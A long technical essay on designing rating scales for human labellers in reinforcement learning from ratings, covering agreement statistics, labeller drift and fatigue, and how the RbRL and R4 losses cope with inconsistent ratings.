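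The final increase, from 0.706 to 0.791 for helpfulness, came without any new judgments, from removing the roughly 10% of samples on which annotators' helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. This may be sensible if the disagreements were mistakes, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some reflect real differences in taste. Dropping these samples also takes some of the hardest cases out of the training data.

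Complexity has fairly concrete descriptions but a lower kappa than helpfulness, and much of this difference seems to come from the answers being rated rather than from the definitions. Kappa tends to be low when most items get similar ratings, and the answers varied much less in complexity (a standard deviation of 0.70 points) than in helpfulness (1.27). A rough calculation from the final figures suggests that two annotators typically differed by between 0.7 and 1 point on every scale.

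Figures from related datasets vary even more. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) used the difference between two answers' helpfulness ratings as a graded comparison, and found an agreement of only 0.389 for HelpSteer2. This is partly to be expected, since the difference contains the errors in both ratings. The analysis also covered about 12,000 pairs, while the filtered dataset has 10,681. Agreement was 0.268 for MultiPref, in which annotators compared answers directly and marked the better one as slightly or significantly better. Yet *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a successor to HelpSteer2 that also uses comparisons, reports 0.890. Since two datasets of comparisons can differ this much, we can learn little about the wording of a scale from agreement figures unless everything else stays the same.

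### Agreeing on the wrong thing

Labellers told to count hops will probably agree with each other, but this doesn't show that more hops are better. A clear definition can even hide a flaw in what is being measured. Without one, labellers would rely on their own judgment, and some would mark down a robot that makes tiny hops. The organiser could then tell from their disagreement that something was wrong.

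It is better to test the definitions separately from the labellers than to drop them, because labellers can also reward the wrong things when classes are vague, and those mistakes are harder to identify. The organiser can take pairs of clips from neighbouring classes and ask people who know the goal, but have not read the definitions, which clip is better. If they often prefer the clip from the lower class, either the classes are in the wrong order or the definitions leave out something important.

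Some evidence suggests that guidance can direct annotators' attention to substance. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to sort the reasons annotators gave for preferring one answer to another. About 90% of the reasons mentioned factors close to the five HelpSteer scales, while only 5.9% mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned sycophantic factors, such as similarity to the prompt. The researchers credit their instruction to focus on substance, but they had no comparison group without it. Annotators can also be influenced by an attractive style without mentioning it, and may only have learned which reasons are acceptable to give.

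Definitions can also conflict. In Wang and colleagues' guidelines, the summary of the correctness scale includes a box for answers that fail to address a false premise in the prompt, but in the detailed instructions the corresponding box is for prompts based on a false premise. If someone asks why Napoleon won at Waterloo and the answer explains that he lost, an annotator following the summary should leave the box empty, while one following the detailed instructions should tick it. More care or training would not make them agree, because both are following the guidelines.

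### Behaviour that nobody foresaw

The agent's behaviour changes during training, so it will eventually do something the definitions don't anticipate. Hopper might learn to shuffle forward without lifting its foot. Under the four-class scale this belongs in class 1, because the robot stays up and never hops. It would get the same rating as a robot that stands still, although it is moving in the right direction. A labeller using "bad" and "good" could have taken the forward movement into account.

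This is an advantage of vague words, but each labeller would allow for the shuffling differently. Asking labellers to report odd cases, as in the rules above, keeps the ratings consistent while the organiser decides whether to add a class or change a definition.

Ratings made before and after a definition changes follow different rules, so the organiser should store the version of the definitions with every rating and have labellers rate the affected clips again. Looking for odd cases in a pilot also helps, since changing a definition takes less work before the main rating starts.

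### Several qualities on one scale

When one scale covers several qualities, labellers have to rank every combination of those qualities in a single order. The correctness scale in HelpSteer2 covers both accuracy and completeness. Under its descriptions, an answer with one trivial invented detail can get at most a 2, while an accurate answer that leaves out something minor can get a 3. Ranking the invented detail as worse may be right for medical advice but wrong for a list of party games.

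Kharyal and colleagues' guidance for Reacher, the simulated arm, has a similar problem. It puts arms that stay close to the target throughout the clip at the top and arms that move too fast at the bottom. An arm that shoots to the target and shakes violently beside it fits both descriptions. Some labellers will rate it high for staying close, and others will rate it low for its speed.

Using a separate scale for each quality avoids this. *Clarifying Anchored Rating Scales Based on Performance Incidents* (Sprecher, 1965) used factor analysis, a statistical method, to split a general quality into meaningful components when developing scales for rating engineers. For Reacher, labellers could rate closeness to the target and control of movement, with three classes for each.

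The two ratings still have to be combined into one reward. Three classes on each scale give nine combinations, which form 36 pairs. In 27 of these, one combination is at least as good as the other on both scales and better on at least one, so the order is clear. In the remaining nine, one arm is closer to the target and the other is better controlled. The organiser has to decide which matters more, or ask labellers to compare examples of those nine pairs. This is extra work, but the same decision then applies to everyone's ratings.

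Wang and colleagues also think that rating verbosity separately can help a reward model distinguish length from quality. Good answers are often longer, so a model trained on simple comparisons may confuse the two, while one that also learns to predict verbosity is less likely to. They think this helped their reward models do well on a standard test, but they did not isolate its effect.

Separate scales only help if people rate the qualities separately. In HelpSteer2, ratings of helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.943, so the second scale added little. This might be because incorrect answers are rarely helpful, or because annotators formed one general impression and used it for both ratings. People often do the latter when they rate employees. Hoffman and colleagues cite a study of two popular rating forms in which the separate qualities accounted for an average of only 7% of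 the variation in ratings. But annotators can rate some qualities separately. In HelpSteer2, the correlation with helpfulness was only 0.18 for complexity and 0.06 for verbosity. If two scales give nearly identical ratings in a pilot that includes clips where the qualities ought to differ, the organiser can drop one.

### An "unsure" option

Labellers sometimes can't apply even a good definition. Kharyal and colleagues encouraged participants to skip a clip if they weren't confident in their rating. In HelpSteer2, annotators instead rated correctness and said how confident they were, using the lowest confidence option when they couldn't verify key information.

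Letting labellers skip unclear clips is quicker and avoids forcing them to guess. But they are most likely to skip clips near the boundary between two categories, so the remaining ratings will look more consistent than the labellers really are, and the reward model will learn less about where that boundary lies. Having labellers rate these clips and mark their doubt avoids this loss, because the organiser can later give uncertain ratings less weight or have someone else check them.

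It also helps to ask why the labeller is unsure. If they couldn't see what happened, the organiser can provide a longer clip or a better camera angle. If they hesitated between two neighbouring classes, either rating is probably close enough to be useful. If the behaviour didn't fit any class, the definitions need to change, and more ratings under the old ones won't help.

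## Measuring whether labellers are consistent

To find out whether labellers apply the definitions consistently, the organiser needs several ratings of some clips. This doesn't have to add to the labellers' work. Kharyal and colleagues collected 159 Reacher ratings from each participant but trained each reward model on only 100 of them, so hidden repeats could have replaced some of the other 59 clips.

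*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes the methodologist Krippendorff's three kinds of reliability. Stability is how consistent each labeller is with themselves, reproducibility is how consistent labellers are with each other, and accuracy is how close their labels are to a known standard. Labellers who all make the same mistake every time are stable and reproducible but not accurate.

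### Five checks

The quantities in this procedure are rules of thumb.

1. Run a practice round. Labellers rate about 15 clips that range from the worst behaviour to the best, then compare their answers with the organiser's and ask questions. The organiser discards these ratings.
2. Hide repeats among the clips. About one clip in ten comes back without warning, sometimes in the same session and sometimes on another day.
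3. Give everyone a shared set of about 50 clips, mixed in with the rest.
4. Spread reference clips, whose quality the organiser already knows, through the start, middle and end of every session.
5. Look at how often each person uses each class, and whether they give long runs of the same rating.

| Check | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Practice round | Misread instructions | Anything that changes later |
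| Hidden repeats | Random error, and drift if most changes go the same way | Labellers who steadily apply the wrong standard |
| Shared set | Class boundaries or ideas of quality that differ between people | Drift that affects everyone equally |
| Reference clips | Drift, including drift that everyone shares | Problems with behaviour that the reference clips don't show |
| Distribution of ratings | Unused classes and careless labelling | Errors that leave the totals unchanged |

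Tests of video quality also begin with practice clips. According to Fora Soft, a video software company, the international standard for these tests calls for about five in the first session and three in each later one. The organisers discard the scores from these clips because ratings are unstable until people have seen the range of quality.

Repeats tend to overstate consistency, because labellers may recognise a clip and remember their answer. *Correction as Annotation* (2026), in which one person marked up the grammar of medieval Latin documents, reports over 99% agreement on word sequences that came up again weeks or months later. It treats this as an upper limit, because consistency is easiest on repeated material. Small samples also give imprecise estimates. A labeller who repeats their rating 76% of the time in the long run could easily score between 57% and 95% on 20 repeats.

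Two people who differ only in their class boundaries will put the clips in the shared set in the same order. If their orders differ, and each person keeps to their own order when rating the clips again, they probably have different ideas of good behaviour.

Reference clips are necessary because average ratings alone can't separate labeller drift from changes in the agent's behaviour. A pool of similar clips for each level of quality is best, since a labeller who sees one clip ten times will soon memorise it.

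### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose a labeller rates 100 clips twice, with these results:

| First rating | Second: bad | Second: neutral | Second: good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 24 | 6 | 0 |
| Neutral | 6 | 28 | 6 |
| Good | 0 | 6 | 24 |

The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of clips that got the same rating twice. In this case it is (24 + 28 + 24)/100, or 76%. It is easy to understand, but it can be high by chance. If two people each call nine clips in ten "bad" at random, they would agree on about 82% of clips.

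Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The labeller used the three classes for 30%, 40% and 30% of clips both times, so *p*ₑ is 0.3² + 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.34. Kappa is therefore 0.42/0.66, or 0.64. Kappa suits two sets of ratings whose classes have no order, such as types of failure.

Our classes have an order, and the labeller never confused "bad" with "good". Weighted kappa takes the order into account. In the quadratic version, a difference of one class gets a penalty of 1 and a difference of two gets a penalty of 4. The average penalty here is 0.24. If the two sets of ratings were unrelated, they would differ by one class on 48% of clips and by two on 18%, for an average penalty of 1.20. Weighted kappa is 1 − 0.24/1.20, or 0.80.

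Krippendorff's alpha is also 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It allows any number of labellers and works when some ratings are missing, so it suits projects where each clip goes to a few people from a larger group. The user chooses how much each kind of disagreement counts. In the example, alpha is 0.64 if all disagreements count equally and 0.80 if each is weighted by the square of the difference between the two ratings.

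*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used alpha for exactly this kind of incomplete data, from people rating the similarity of AI answers on a five-point scale. Alpha was 0.61 for similarity of form but only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Yet when people rated a pair again after a long delay, their ratings never changed by more than one point. Labellers can thus be fairly steady individually and still disagree with each other. (Agreement within one point is a lenient test, though. Two people choosing at random among five classes would pass it 52% of the time.)

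The intraclass correlation treats ratings as numbers and measures how much of their variation comes from differences between clips. It suits long numerical scales and averages of several people's ratings, but is less suitable for an ordinal scale such as "bad", "neutral" and "good".

The intraclass correlation has versions that can give quite different values for the same ratings. Suppose one labeller rates five clips 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another rates them 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The "consistency" version ignores the constant difference and gives 1, while the "absolute agreement" version counts it as disagreement and gives 0.83. Absolute agreement is safer if the reward model will be trained on everyone's ratings as one set.

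Averages can be reliable even when individual ratings are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026) compared random halves of people's judgments of advertising in AI answers and found a reliability of 0.975 when the adverts carried labels and 0.966 when they did not. The overall preferences were therefore reproducible, but these figures don't measure how consistent any one person was.

Correcting for chance doesn't help if the sample lacks variety. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators judged whether 400 user preferences were still valid, and both said yes every time. Agreement was 100%, but kappa was undefined because chance agreement was also 100%. The result doesn't show whether they would have agreed on an invalid preference. Consistency checks should therefore include clips from every class, even those that are rare in the main work.

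### Comparing scales of different lengths

If the organiser merges "neutral" with "good" in the worked example, the 12 of the 24 disagreements that were between those two classes disappear, even though the labeller hasn't changed.

| Measure | Three classes | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 76% | 88% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Quadratically weighted kappa | 0.80 | 0.71 |
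| Rank correlation between the two sets | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Pairs in the right order | 88% | 75% |

Exact agreement and ordinary kappa can both rise when a scale is reduced to fewer categories, even though the ratings become less informative. Correcting agreement for chance therefore doesn't make it a fair way to compare scales of different lengths.

Rank correlation across repeats is a better guide because it measures how well one set of ratings preserves the order of the other. It falls here because the merged ratings no longer separate neutral clips from good ones. But it doesn't change when standards shift uniformly, so it can't replace the reference clips.

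The last row tests whether the ratings recover known differences. It shows how often the second ratings put two clips from different classes in the right order, assuming the first ratings were all correct and counting ties as half right. In practice, the organiser needs pairs whose order is known independently, such as clips with clearly different scores in a simulator. This test also identifies labellers who consistently reward the wrong thing.

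*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) includes an example of misleading raw agreement. Two people classified failures of AI memory systems. They agreed on 83.3% of cases when the question was yes or no, and on 50.0% when they used the full set of categories, but the kappas were almost identical, at 0.43 and 0.42. Raw agreement alone would have made the longer list look much worse. The audit covered only about a dozen cases, so neither kappa is precise.

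### Fatigue, drift and learning

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence on declining agreement. Three native speakers of Setswana, a southern African language, labelled 3,565 tweets by sentiment. They first trained on 65 tweets in two rounds and discussed their disagreements between rounds. The guidelines included six worked examples for each category.

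Agreement still fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch of 500 tweets to 0.60 in the seventh. The kappa for the whole project was 0.76, which a common rule of thumb calls "excellent", so the overall figure hid the decline. (This version of kappa assumes that every class is equally likely by chance, which makes agreement look better when people hardly use some of the classes.)

Tweets that people labelled quickly caused no more disagreement than others, and the length of the tweets made little difference. Abdulmumin and colleagues suspect that annotators went onto "autopilot", because runs of the same label grew from an average of about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9. This is fairly weak evidence, since runs would average about 1.6 even if the labels came in random order, given how often each label appears in the final dataset.

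Timing was the best predictor of agreement. Kappa was 0.98 when all three people labelled a tweet within a minute of each other, and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time interpret borderline cases similarly, and recommend a limited time window for each batch.

Another possibility is that the annotators talked to each other. They labelled 901 tweets within a minute of one another, but only 120 between a minute and an hour apart, which would be surprising if each worked at their own pace. If they did, the early agreement was too high to be a fair baseline, and the decline exaggerates the effect of fatigue. Labellers should rate the shared set separately.

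A labeller's accuracy can also change suddenly. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) analyses people who each labelled 200 small photographs in one session, with an average accuracy of 94.9%. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply, passing only six of ten attention checks. Two others changed more gradually and still passed the checks, so attention checks don't detect all drift. The researchers picked these three because their accuracy changed, so we can't tell how common such changes are.

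A labeller's use of a category may also change between sessions. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled a stylistic habit in research papers, with "annoying" as one of the labels. In one part of the data, one annotator's rate of "annoying" labels rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between batches labelled on different days, but stayed flat within each batch. This rise was barely visible in the 80 hidden repeats, where only two of that annotator's labels changed to or from "annoying". To detect such changes in rare categories, an organiser needs to include many repeats or compare the totals between sessions.

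The direction of changes helps separate drift from random error. In the worked example, 12 clips moved up a class and 12 moved down, which looks random. If 20 had moved down and 4 up, drift would be a much better explanation, because chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 0.2% of the time.

A change in a labeller's standards may be an improvement. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 25 annotators identified techniques of social influence in dialogues. Each annotator labelled 30 texts, then about 175 others, then the original 30 again. The average alpha between an annotator's two sets of labels was only 0.44. Annotators became more certain of their answers, but agreement between them barely changed, from 0.319 to 0.327, which is a reason not to treat confidence as evidence of consistency.

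The later labels were slightly better for training language models. With 30 labelled examples, one model's overlap with the test labels was 0.536 using the later labels and 0.521 using the earlier ones. Markiewicz and colleagues see this as a sign that the annotators were becoming more competent. However, after the first 30 texts the annotators had a session to clarify the instructions, and they labelled the test texts after it. The later labels may match the test labels better only because both followed the same clarifications.

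If labellers have learned something, the organiser should ask them to rate the early clips again instead of pushing them back to their old standard. Better agreement alone doesn't make the old ratings usable. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rated 250 texts a second time and agreed with each other more than they had the first time. Their new scores had a correlation of 0.678 with each other, which was higher than either annotator's correlation with their own first scores.

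### Matching the repair to the pattern

More training is a natural response to inconsistent ratings, but it won't help with every problem.

| Pattern | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers confuse two neighbouring classes | Unclear class boundary | Add a rule for borderline clips, or merge the classes if that fails |
| One person rates everything higher or lower, but in the same order | Personal class boundaries | Go through clips with agreed ratings, then test again |
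| Everyone's ratings of the reference clips move the same way | Shared drift | Show anchor examples before each session and repeat the affected ratings |
| One person's repeats vary widely | Fatigue, carelessness or a poor view of the behaviour | Shorten sessions and check the clips before excluding anyone |
| Nobody uses a class | No such behaviour yet, or an overly extreme definition | Include a clip that belongs there and see how people rate it |

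*CUA-SWE* (2026) shows why individual disagreements are worth examining. Two reviewers labelled 32 recordings of software agents. They agreed completely on some observable events, such as whether the agent had looked at relevant behaviour on screen, but less well on stages that needed interpretation, such as diagnosis. Many disagreements were about whether to write "not observed" or "unknown", which a clearer rule might fix. The researchers then examined 110 differences and changed only 17 of the main reviewer's labels, so a disagreement doesn't mean the original label was wrong.

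A rule may not be enough to make labellers agree when the cases are ambiguous. Abdulmumin and colleagues' guidelines explained how to separate negative tweets from neutral ones, yet pairs of annotators disagreed between these two labels 1,448 times, more than between any other two. The next most common confusion, between positive and neutral, had 420 disagreements. Many of the tweets made political points indirectly or ironically, and people can read those differently even if they know the rule.

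### When people really do want different things

One labeller may prefer a robot that moves quickly, while another prefers one that is unlikely to break. Training them to give the same ratings would improve every agreement statistic but hide their different preferences. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) recommends the word "variation" for such cases, because "disagreement" implies that the two views can't both be right.

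Whether to train labellers to remove the difference depends on whose goal the agent should serve. If a factory has decided that its robot must avoid damage, labellers who reward speed are not doing the task, and training them is reasonable. If the agent is meant to serve people like the labellers, training them would replace their preferences with the organiser's instructions.

If two labellers disagree because their values differ, each should give similar ratings on another day and to other clips that raise the same issue. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. It's hard to see any value behind those ratings. But consistency isn't enough to show that values differ, because labellers may reliably interpret a word differently. One may take "helpful" to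 mean informative and another emotionally supportive. They may still want the same thing from the AI, and better instructions could resolve the disagreement.

Asking labellers for their reasons can show whether they disagree about what happened in a clip or about which events matter. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) studied judgments of whether one sentence follows from another and found that annotators who gave the same kind of reason usually chose the same label. Labellers who describe different events should watch the clip again, but more practice is unlikely to help if they describe the same events and care about different ones.

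Real preferences can also be weak. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared AI answers to their own questions and repeated 75 comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. Consistency was 73.9% when they had originally called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better", though the samples are too small to be sure that these rates differ. A single contrary rating is therefore poor evidence of a lasting difference in values.

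Excluding inconsistent raters can change whose views count. Ghafouri and colleagues analysed ratings of how harmful prompts were, on a scale from 0 to 100. The less consistent half of the raters gave scores 13.2 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale itself may explain part of the link between consistency and higher scores, since someone who rates nearly everything 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Before excluding anyone, an organiser should test raters on clips whose order nobody disputes, and check whether the exclusions would mostly remove people on one side of a disagreement.

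## Learning a reward from inconsistent ratings

Even carefully trained and checked labellers will contradict themselves and each other on some segments, and the reward model has to learn from those ratings. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's returns fit the ratings. Some kinds of inconsistency largely cancel out in this process, but others remain however many ratings there are, unless the method takes account of who gave each one.

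### How RbRL predicts a rating

White and colleagues' method, RbRL, uses the reward model to predict how likely the labeller is to choose each class, and then compares the prediction with the actual rating:

1. Rescale the returns. The reward model gives each rated segment a return *R*. The method converts it to a number *x* between 0 (the lowest return) and 1 (the highest), using *x* = (*R* − lowest) / (highest − lowest).
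2. Place the boundaries so that each class holds as many segments as the labeller put in it. If the labeller rated four of ten segments "bad", three "neutral" and three "good", one boundary lies halfway between the fourth and fifth lowest returns and the other halfway between the seventh and eighth.
3. Calculate the probability of each class from the distance between *x* and the boundaries.
4. Calculate the loss, which is −ln(*Q*) for each segment, where *Q* is the probability of the class that the labeller chose. The total over all segments is the cross-entropy loss.

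In step 3, the probability of class *i*, which runs from boundary *b*ᵢ to boundary *b*ᵢ₊₁, is

*Q*ᵢ = e^(−*k*(*x* − *b*ᵢ)(*x* − *b*ᵢ₊₁)) / *Z*

Here *Z* is the sum of the numerator over all classes, so the probabilities add up to 1. The product of the two brackets is negative if *x* is inside the class and positive if it is outside, so the class that contains *x* is always the most likely. The constant *k* represents how reliable the labeller is.

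White and colleagues illustrate the formula with five classes of equal width and *k* = 30. A segment at *x* = 0.45 is in the third class, fairly close to its lower boundary:

| Class | Range of *x* | Probability | Loss if the labeller chose this class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very bad | 0–0.2 | 0.02 | 4.16 |
| Bad | 0.2–0.4 | 0.31 | 1.16 |
| OK | 0.4–0.6 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Good | 0.6–0.8 | 0.09 | 2.36 |
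| Very good | 0.8–1 | 0.001 | 6.56 |

In RbRL, a rating two classes too high produces a far larger cross-entropy loss than a rating one class too high, as the table shows, because all five probabilities come from a single return. Wu and colleagues object that cross-entropy treats the classes as unrelated, so that confusing "ok" with "good" is as bad as confusing it with "very good". Their objection would apply to an ordinary classifier, which can give each class any probability.

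### Setting *k* and the number of classes together

For the same *k*, the probability of a correct rating depends on the number of classes. With five equal classes and *k* = 30, a segment in the middle of the third class has a 0.62 probability of getting the right rating. With ten equal classes and the same *k*, a segment in the middle of the fifth class has only a 0.31 probability.

Raising *k* to 120 would bring this back to 0.62, because *k* has to grow with the square of the number of classes to keep the probability the same. But this assumes the labeller judges quality more precisely on the longer scale. If their impressions are equally precise on both scales, *k* should only double, to 60, which gives a probability of 0.44.

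In practice, the best *k* may have little to do with the labeller. *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested values from 0.1 to 10 with error-free simulated ratings. With White and colleagues' formula, *k* = 1 gave the highest average reward in four of the six combinations of robot and number of classes, although the highest values should have worked best if *k* only represented reliability. With six equal classes and *k* = 1, a segment in the middle of the third class has only a 0.18 probability of getting the right rating, barely better than one in six. The value of *k* seems to matter partly because it changes how strongly each rating affects training.

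Rose and colleagues also tried a formula based on the distance from *x* to the middle of each class. When the classes have the same width, it gives the same probabilities as the original. But RbRL's class widths depend on the ratings, so they usually differ. If one class runs from 0 to 0.1 and the next from 0.1 to 0.9, a segment at 0.2 is closer to the middle of the first class, so the new formula gives that class the higher probability even though the segment lies in the second. With the original formula, the most probable class always changes at the boundary.

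### From a wrong label to the agent

Suppose the labeller means to call the segment at 0.45 "ok" but hits the key for "good". The loss rises from 0.56 to 2.36, and training now pushes the segment's return up much harder. If we keep the boundaries fixed, the strength of the push is

2*k* × (middle of the chosen class − average of the class middles, weighted by their probabilities)

The weighted average for this segment is 0.45. The correct rating gives a push of 60 × (0.50 − 0.45) = 3, and the wrong one gives 60 × (0.70 − 0.45) = 15.

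The reward model can raise a segment's return only by giving higher rewards to the states and actions in it. If the segment shows a stumble, the model learns to reward some of the movements in that stumble, and probably similar movements elsewhere. Because the agent is trained to maximise reward, this encourages it to stumble. Labellers can correct the mistake if they keep rating while the agent trains, but not in the offline setting.

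A wrong label can also affect other segments. In the example with ten segments, if the labeller rates one of the three "neutral" segments "good", the counts change from 4, 3 and 3 to 4, 2 and 4. The upper boundary then moves down past one segment, which the labeller may have rated correctly.

Rescaling can cause a larger problem. Suppose five segments, one in each class, have returns of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. If a string of overgenerous ratings raises the highest return to 210, the other four fall between 0 and 0.15 after rescaling. With *k* = 30, the second segment was 6.5 times as likely to be in its own class as in the next one up before the change. Afterwards it is only 1.08 times as likely, so the model hardly distinguishes the two classes.

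Some methods also use the ratings to train the policy directly. Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, push the policy away from segments in every class except the highest, and most strongly from those in the lowest. A good segment mislabelled "very bad" would then push the policy away from good behaviour even if the reward model had ignored the label. The method summarises the segments in each class by their average and spread, so one mislabelled segment matters less in a large class than in a small one.

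Errors in the learned reward don't always make the agent worse. Kharyal and colleagues measured how closely learned rewards matched the simulator's ordering of behaviour, where 1 means complete agreement. In a simulated running task, their method R4 scored 0.60, while PEBBLE, a method trained on comparisons, scored 0.88. But R4's agents averaged 748 points and PEBBLE's averaged 464. Some ordering mistakes may concern behaviour the agent would avoid anyway. The agreement scores are also not directly comparable, because the researchers calculated each method's score on the behaviour that came up during its own training.

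Kharyal and colleagues trained several reward models and averaged them in their online experiments. This doesn't remove labelling errors, because all the models learn from the same ratings. Their agents also recalculated the rewards for stored experience after every update, which is more useful because correcting a label then also corrects what the agent learns from that experience.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

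Random errors become less harmful as the number of ratings grows. Suppose a labeller using classes 0 to 4 picks a class at random one time in five. Segments that belong in class 4 will get an average rating of 3.6, and segments that belong in class 0 will average 0.4. These averages are closer together but still in the right order, and more ratings make that order easier to see. Labellers don't have to rate the same segment many times, because the reward model also learns from ratings of similar segments.

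Differences in class boundaries are harder to deal with. Suppose a lenient labeller draws the boundaries at qualities of 10, 25, 40 and 60, and a strict labeller draws them at 30, 50, 70 and 90. They both rate two types of run, A and B:

| Run | Quality | Lenient rating | Strict rating | Average if they share the runs equally | Average if the lenient labeller rates 20% of A and 80% of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
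| A | 65 | 4 | 2 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| B | 45 | 3 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

Both labellers rate A one class above B, but when the lenient labeller rates most of the B runs, B ranks above A in the pooled ratings. Collecting more ratings with the same division of work would not correct this.

Such a division could easily arise if the lenient labeller works on Monday, when the agent mostly produces B runs, and the strict one works on Friday, when the agent has learned to produce A runs. Giving clips to labellers at random prevents the reversal. If every labeller's ratings rise with quality, the average rating does too, as long as each labeller rates the same share of every type of run.

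Random allocation can't fix drift in a labeller's standards, because nobody can rate the agent's later behaviour at the start of training. If a labeller becomes stricter over time, the effect is the same as if a lenient labeller had rated the early clips and a strict one had rated the late clips. Adding early clips to later sessions helps, because the labeller then rates some of the old behaviour by the new standard.

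A single labeller who is always strict causes fewer problems. RbRL sets the boundaries from that labeller's own counts, so it doesn't need a definition of what they mean by "good". But their strictness still determines which differences the ratings record. Rose and colleagues simulated this by changing the reward range that they divided into classes. For Cheetah, White and colleagues' formula worked best with a maximum of 25 points for two classes and 20 for six. Even perfectly consistent labellers could therefore produce better or worse agents depending on where they draw the boundaries.

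### Learning only the order

R4 avoids class boundaries by using only the order of the classes. At each training step it does the following:

1. Pick one segment at random from each class.
2. Calculate the segments' returns with the reward model and rank them, starting from 0 for the lowest.
3. Take the difference between each segment's rank and its class number, square it, and average the results.

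For example, suppose segments from classes 0, 1 and 2 have returns of 12, 30 and 25. Their ranks are 0, 2 and 1, so the loss is (0² + 1² + 1²)/3 = 0.67. If the returns were 12, 25 and 30, or 12, 13 and 900, the loss would be zero. To make training more stable, Kharyal and colleagues repeat the draw 64 times for each update.

An ordinary rank changes only when one return overtakes another, so it can't be used during training to work out which small adjustments would help. R4 therefore uses soft ranks, which change gradually as two returns approach each other. Two nearly equal returns might have soft ranks of 1.4 and 1.6 instead of 1 and 2.

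Kharyal and colleagues prove that every reward function that puts the rated classes in the right order, including the labeller's own, minimises this loss, a property they call completeness. They also prove minimality, which means that no reward function that gets the order wrong minimises the loss. Both results still hold if the soft ranks differ slightly from ordinary ones. With five classes, the error in each rank has to stay below about 0.39.

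They also show that RbRL's loss can rule out the labeller's real reward function. For example, with five equal classes and *k* = 30, the loss pulls segments in the middle classes towards the centre of their class. If one segment rated "good" is much better than another, the loss pushes their returns together, although the labeller never said they were equally good.

R4's guarantees require that the reward model can represent the labeller's reward function and that the ratings contain no errors. If a labeller rates one segment 2 and then 3, no reward function can satisfy both ratings. The guarantees also cover only the rated segments. Many reward functions may order 100 segments correctly but assign different rewards to a kind of behaviour that none of the segments shows, and an agent could learn that behaviour.

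A separate analysis deals with random errors. If μ is the average rating that a segment would get, and the soft rank is *r*, the expected squared error is

(*r* − μ)² + variance of the rating

The reward model can't change the variance, so the loss is smallest when the rank equals the average rating. R4 can therefore recover the right order even if many individual ratings are wrong, as long as the averages are in the right order. This would not help with the A and B runs above, where uneven pooling reversed the averages.

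Rating errors also change which segments R4 picks, an effect the analysis leaves out. R4 takes one segment from every class, so a segment that is alone in its class appears in every draw, while each segment in a class of 40 appears in only one draw in 40. If the lone rating was a mistake, R4 will repeat it throughout training, whereas in RbRL each rating enters the loss once. This is a realistic risk, because several of Kharyal and colleagues' participants used some classes only once.

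### Tests with simulated errors and with people

Kharyal and colleagues tested the effect of errors on Inverted Double Pendulum, in which a moving cart balances two linked poles. They moved a set percentage of the simulated ratings by one class, with up and down equally likely. Without errors, R4 and RbRL reached similar final results. R4 with 80% of its ratings changed did about as well as RbRL with 10% changed.

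Even with an 80% error rate, the ratings preserve most of the order. The other offline experiments on this task used four classes. On such a scale, a segment from the third class would get a higher rating than one from the second 68% of the time, the same rating 16% of the time, and a lower rating 16% of the time. Errors in both directions also leave the average ratings in order, which is the case that R4's analysis covers.

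It is less clear why RbRL did so badly. The push on a segment's return depends on the middle of the chosen class, so when classes have equal width, errors of one class up and one class down cancel out in RbRL too. The boundaries, the rescaling or the training settings may have caused the difference, but Kharyal and colleagues did not test these separately. They also ran this test on only one task and did not try errors that mostly go in one direction, such as those caused by drift.

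They then trained agents on ratings from real people. For each participant, they took 100 ratings, trained five reward models with each method, and trained an agent on each model. The table shows the agents' average scores under the simulator's own reward, where higher is better:

| Task | R4 | RbRL |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −27.65 | −44.62 |
| Hopper | 1,410 | 724 |

Both differences are statistically significant (*p* < 0.006). Because the two methods used the same people's ratings, this is good evidence that the choice of loss matters. Nobody rated a clip twice, so we don't know how inconsistent the participants were or how well either method handles inconsistency. Each reward model also learned from only one person, so the study did not test pooling ratings from several people.

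The Reacher results are not very good in absolute terms. The clips that Kharyal and colleagues collected each showed a whole episode, and their average score was −13.27. Agents trained with R4 typically scored lower than that, and those trained with RbRL scored about as low as the worst clip (−45.03). This may be partly because participants wanted something different from what the simulator rewards.

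### Giving each labeller their own boundaries

The most direct remedy for lenient and strict labellers is a statistical model that estimates separate boundaries for each person. The reward model still gives every segment one return, but the same return can lead to different ratings. In a common version, the probability that a labeller rates a segment above boundary *b* is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*q* − *b*)/*s*))

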